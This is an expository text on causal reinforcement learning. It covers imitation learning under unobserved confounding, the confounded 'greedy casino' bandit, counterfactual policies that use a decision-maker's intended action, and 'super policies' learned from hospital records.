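The regret guarantee grows with the square root of the number of scopes and with the size of the tables, so removing redundant scopes improves it. In the order-form example, choosing a form and then a drug according to the form is redundant because the form carries no information about the infection. The hospital would do just as well by setting the drug alone.

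## What if the recorded decision-maker knew more than the learner?

The doctors in the order-form example recognised each patient's infection, and a hospital that chose the drugs itself lost the use of that knowledge. A learner that tries to keep the knowledge by copying the doctors often fails when the records omit what they saw. But if the learner can find out what a doctor intends to do before choosing an action itself, that intention can be useful even when the doctor chooses badly.

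### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from records of an expert's behaviour. The records usually omit the reward, so the program can't work out which actions are best and tries to do as well as the expert instead. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, estimates how often the expert takes each action in each recorded situation and acts with the same frequencies.

Suppose an expert sees the result U of a fair coin flip and earns a reward whenever the chosen action X equals U. The expert always picks X = U, and so always succeeds. If the records omit the coin, they show only that the expert picks each action half the time. A program that matches these frequencies exactly succeeds half the time, and it can't do better without seeing the coin.

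Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which drones film a highway and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified model, the human driver always responds correctly, while a program that copies the driver's response to the recorded variables succeeds half the time.

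Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the records, a policy that matches it in every model with the same diagram. Their test is close to the backdoor criterion. Let Z be a set of variables the learner can see before acting. If Z blocks every path between the action X and the reward Y that remains after the arrows out of X are erased, the learner matches the expert by choosing x with probability P(x | z). They prove that if no such Z exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee a match. No such Z exists in the coin example, because the path X ↔ Y stays open whatever the learner sees.

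In the front-door diagram, an analyst with a record of the outcome can identify the effect of every action, but the diagram does not guarantee that a learner can match the expert. The recorded data may still make this possible. In the earlier front-door example, 40% of the doctors' patients recovered, and the formula gave recovery rates of 48% with the drug and 32% without it. Suppose the doctors' aim was long-term survival, which nobody recorded and which depends on treatment and frailty only through recovery. A learner that gives the drug to half the patients at random gets 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 32% = 40% recovery, and therefore the same survival rate as the doctors.

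One experiment used modified drone recordings that also show the braking of a car on the left. The unrecorded tail light influences both the driver and that car, and unrecorded weather influences that car's braking and the reward, so the braking is a collider (a common effect of two other variables). Zhang and colleagues measured how far each program's distribution of rewards was from the expert's. The distance was 0.0018 for a program that used only the speed of the car in front and 0.2937 for one that also used the braking. The reward was simulated, so the test confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real driving data have this structure.

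When there are several decisions, a later one can make up for a mistake in an earlier one. Suppose the expert sees a coin that the learner can't see, sets the first action equal to it, and then repeats that action. A recorded variable Z, which also equals the coin, appears between the two decisions, and the reward depends on whether the second action equals Z. A learner that copies the rule "repeat your first action" succeeds half the time, because it had to guess the first action. It always succeeds if it instead sets its second action equal to Z, as the expert's was.

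Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a complete test for such sequences of decisions. It works backwards from the last decision and treats the learner as already making the later ones. In 10,000 random models with a diagram of this kind, their method's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for cloning with every available variable. Even the larger gap is small, so examples in which copying halves the success rate are extreme.

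### The greedy casino

A program that saw the expert's choice in the coin example before acting could simply repeat it and always succeed. A choice can be just as informative when the person chooses badly and doesn't know why. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk and, independently, the lights blink half the time. Both facts steer the gamblers' choices without their noticing. The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino has set the chances of winning accordingly:

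| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each row covers a quarter of the gamblers. Those who choose M1 for themselves win (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 of the time, and so do those who choose M2. The law requires a payout of at least 0.30, so state inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random. They find a payout of (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30 on M1 and (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40)/4 = 0.30 on M2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though it pays gamblers who choose their own machines half the legal minimum.

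Neither the records nor the trial gives any reason to prefer one machine. Standard bandit algorithms, such as UCB and Thompson sampling, also fail because they compare the machines' average payouts and ignore what the gambler was about to do. Both averages are 0.30, so the algorithms find no difference between the machines, however long they run.

But a gambler can do better by noticing which machine is tempting and playing the other one. Gamblers drawn to M1 would win on M2 with probability (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45, and gamblers drawn to M2 would win on M1 with the same probability. Someone who could see both the drunkenness and the lights would do no better, because in every row the better machine is the one the gambler is not drawn to. The gambler's inclination depends on the hidden variables, so it is evidence about them even for a gambler who doesn't know what they are.

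### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

The quantity behind this strategy is

E[Y_x | X = x′]

E[Y_x | X = x′] is the expected outcome of setting X to x for people who would have chosen x′ themselves. It is a counterfactual when x and x′ differ, because these people would not have chosen x. E[Y | do(x)] averages over everyone, so it mixes the two kinds of gambler. The new decision rule is to find the person's inclination x′ and then choose the x with the highest E[Y_x | X = x′].

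When x equals x′, ordinary records give the answer, here 0.15. With two actions, records and a trial together give the rest. The trial's payout on M2 is an average over gamblers drawn to M2 and gamblers drawn to M1:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y_M2 | X = M1]

The unknown term must be 0.45. With three machines, this subtraction would give only an average over the gamblers drawn to the other two machines, which is not enough to advise either group.

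A more general method is to randomise after recording the intention. An experimenter stops each gambler who is about to play, writes down the chosen machine and then tosses a coin to decide which machine the gambler will use. With 2,000 gamblers, the expected results are:

| Drawn to | Assigned to | Gamblers | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 | 500 | 75 |
| M1 | M2 | 500 | 225 |
| M2 | M1 | 500 | 225 |
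| M2 | M2 | 500 | 75 |

Without the first column, the table shows the results of the inspectors' trial, with 300 wins in 1,000 plays on each machine. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) treats data that depend on the individual's hidden circumstances as a third kind of data, alongside passive records and ordinary experiments.

A bandit learner can use the intention in the same way while it learns. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 plays, with the following average regret:

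| Method | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling for each intention separately | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| The same, starting from the records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The loss of 150.5 is the same as from choosing machines by coin toss, 0.15 per play. The last method does best because the records already show what happens to people who follow their inclination, so the learner mainly has to find out what happens to those who don't. In the second casino, M1 looks better in the records (0.40 against 0.15) and M2 looks better in a trial (0.375 against 0.35). The best strategy is again to play the machine the player isn't inclined to choose, which pays 0.45 on average.

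### Using intentions in a sequence of decisions

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim and colleagues, extends this idea to confounded Markov decision processes, including the shop. The manager buys according to the stock S and an unrecorded operating error U₁, with X = S ⊕ U₁. A program that sees both the stock and the manager's intended decision can therefore work out the error. Substituting the error into the profit equation shows that, unless prices change, the shop makes a profit exactly when the final decision differs from the intended one.

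Always doing the opposite of what the manager intends earns 0.9 a day, or 9 in total with the same discounting as before. The best policy based only on the stock earns 8.2 in total, and it comes this close only because errors are so common. If errors occurred on half the days, it would earn 0.5 a day, while reversing the manager's intended action would still earn 0.9.

The program plans in such a process by treating the stock and the intended decision together as the state and solving the ordinary Bellman equation. This works because the shop's hidden causes are drawn afresh each day. If they persisted, earlier intentions would also be evidence about today's causes.

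A policy that can use intentions can also ignore them, so the best such policy is never worse than the best policy without them. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the two are equally good when there is no hidden confounder.

### Super policies learned from old records

In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2026) define a super policy as a rule that chooses an action based on both the recorded situation and another decision-maker's proposed action. The proposal can come from a person or from a program that a person consults. The best super policy is at least as good as both the original decision-maker and the best policy that uses only the recorded situation.

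Hidden confounding alone does not make a policy that uses the decision-maker's intended action strictly better than the ordinary policy. With two actions, the better action must differ among people with the same recorded characteristics, depending on which action the decision-maker would choose for them. This does not happen in the imaginary clinic. Among patients the doctor would give treatment 1, 50% would recover on treatment 0 and 37.5% on treatment 1. Patients the doctor would give treatment 0 would not recover on either, so knowing the doctor's intention never changes the best choice.

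Wang, Shi and Qi illustrate the condition with an example in which the best action depends on a recorded variable and a hidden fair coin. The decision-maker's choice matches the coin with some probability:

| Choice matches the coin | Decision-maker's reward | Best ordinary policy | Best super policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50% of the time | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
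| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Always | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A decision-maker whose choice never matches the coin is as informative as one whose choice always does. At 60%, the choice carries some information about the coin, but too little to change the best action. (The paper's text puts the tie at perfect matching, but its formula gives ties from 30% to 70%.)

Old records pose a difficulty because the action taken in them is always the one proposed. Wang, Shi and Qi solve this with proxies and a bridge function, as in the frailty example, but average the function separately for each recorded choice. For treated patients, the function was 0.75 for a normal grip and 0.25 for a weak one. Of the patients whom doctors left untreated, 26% had a weak grip, so an estimated 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.74 × 0.75 = 62% would have recovered with treatment, compared with the 42% who recovered without it.

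The treatment in that example helps everyone by 20 points, so the doctors' choices don't matter. They do matter in the earlier variant, where the treatment helps only patients who are not frail and lowers recovery by 10 points in the others. If doctors still treat mostly frail patients, the average changes in recovery, compared with treating nobody, are:

| Policy | Change in recovery rate |
|---|---|
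| Follow the doctors | −2 points |
| Treat everyone | +5 points |
| Treat only patients the doctors would not treat | +7 points |
| Treat only patients who are not frail (requires recording frailty) | +10 points |

The evidence from real records is weaker. Wang, Shi and Qi studied 13,011 deteriorating patients in British hospitals, where doctors had decided whether to recommend intensive care. They estimated seven-day survival at 88.70% under the super policy, compared with 88.18% and 88.10% under two ordinary policies, with standard errors of about 0.3 percentage points. They computed these estimates with the same kind of bridge function they used to learn the policies, so invalid proxies could distort both. The method requires that one proxy, whether the patient was close to cardiac arrest, not influence the treatment, but doctors presumably consider it when they recommend intensive care.

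In another set of intensive-care records, the super policy did no better than an ordinary one. A classifier predicted the clinicians' actions from the recorded variables with over 99% accuracy, so the actions could add little information beyond those variables.

### When intentions mislead

A learner that uses intentions needs people to report them truthfully. If a fifth of the casino's gamblers named the machine they did not intend to play, playing the opposite of what each gambler said would win 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39 of the time. If half did, it would win 0.30 of the time, the same as choosing a machine at random. People also have a reason to misreport once they know how a program will use their answers. A doctor who wants a patient to have a drug, and knows that the program tends to reverse orders, may propose withholding it.

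Intentions must also keep the same relation to the hidden variables. Suppose the doctors in the last example discover their mistake and begin treating 80% of patients who are not frail and 20% of the frail. Their choices would then raise recovery by 7 points, but a program that kept reversing them would lower it by 2. The casino could defeat its gamblers in the same way by swapping the payouts of the two machines. A learner can notice such changes if it keeps randomising some decisions after recording the intention, but not if it learned from old records and stopped experimenting.

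The experimenter must also be able to intervene between the intention and the action. Park and Lee note that an experimenter may not be able to measure a counterfactual even when it has a clear mathematical definition, so they require the analyst to state which experiments are possible. A hospital can hold a prescription until a program has checked it, but a driver who swerves to avoid a crash has no time to announce the intention first.

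A program that depends on a person's intentions can't replace that person, because even when it can ask, someone has to propose an action at every decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and offer a planning algorithm for when the program can consult the person only a limited number of times.
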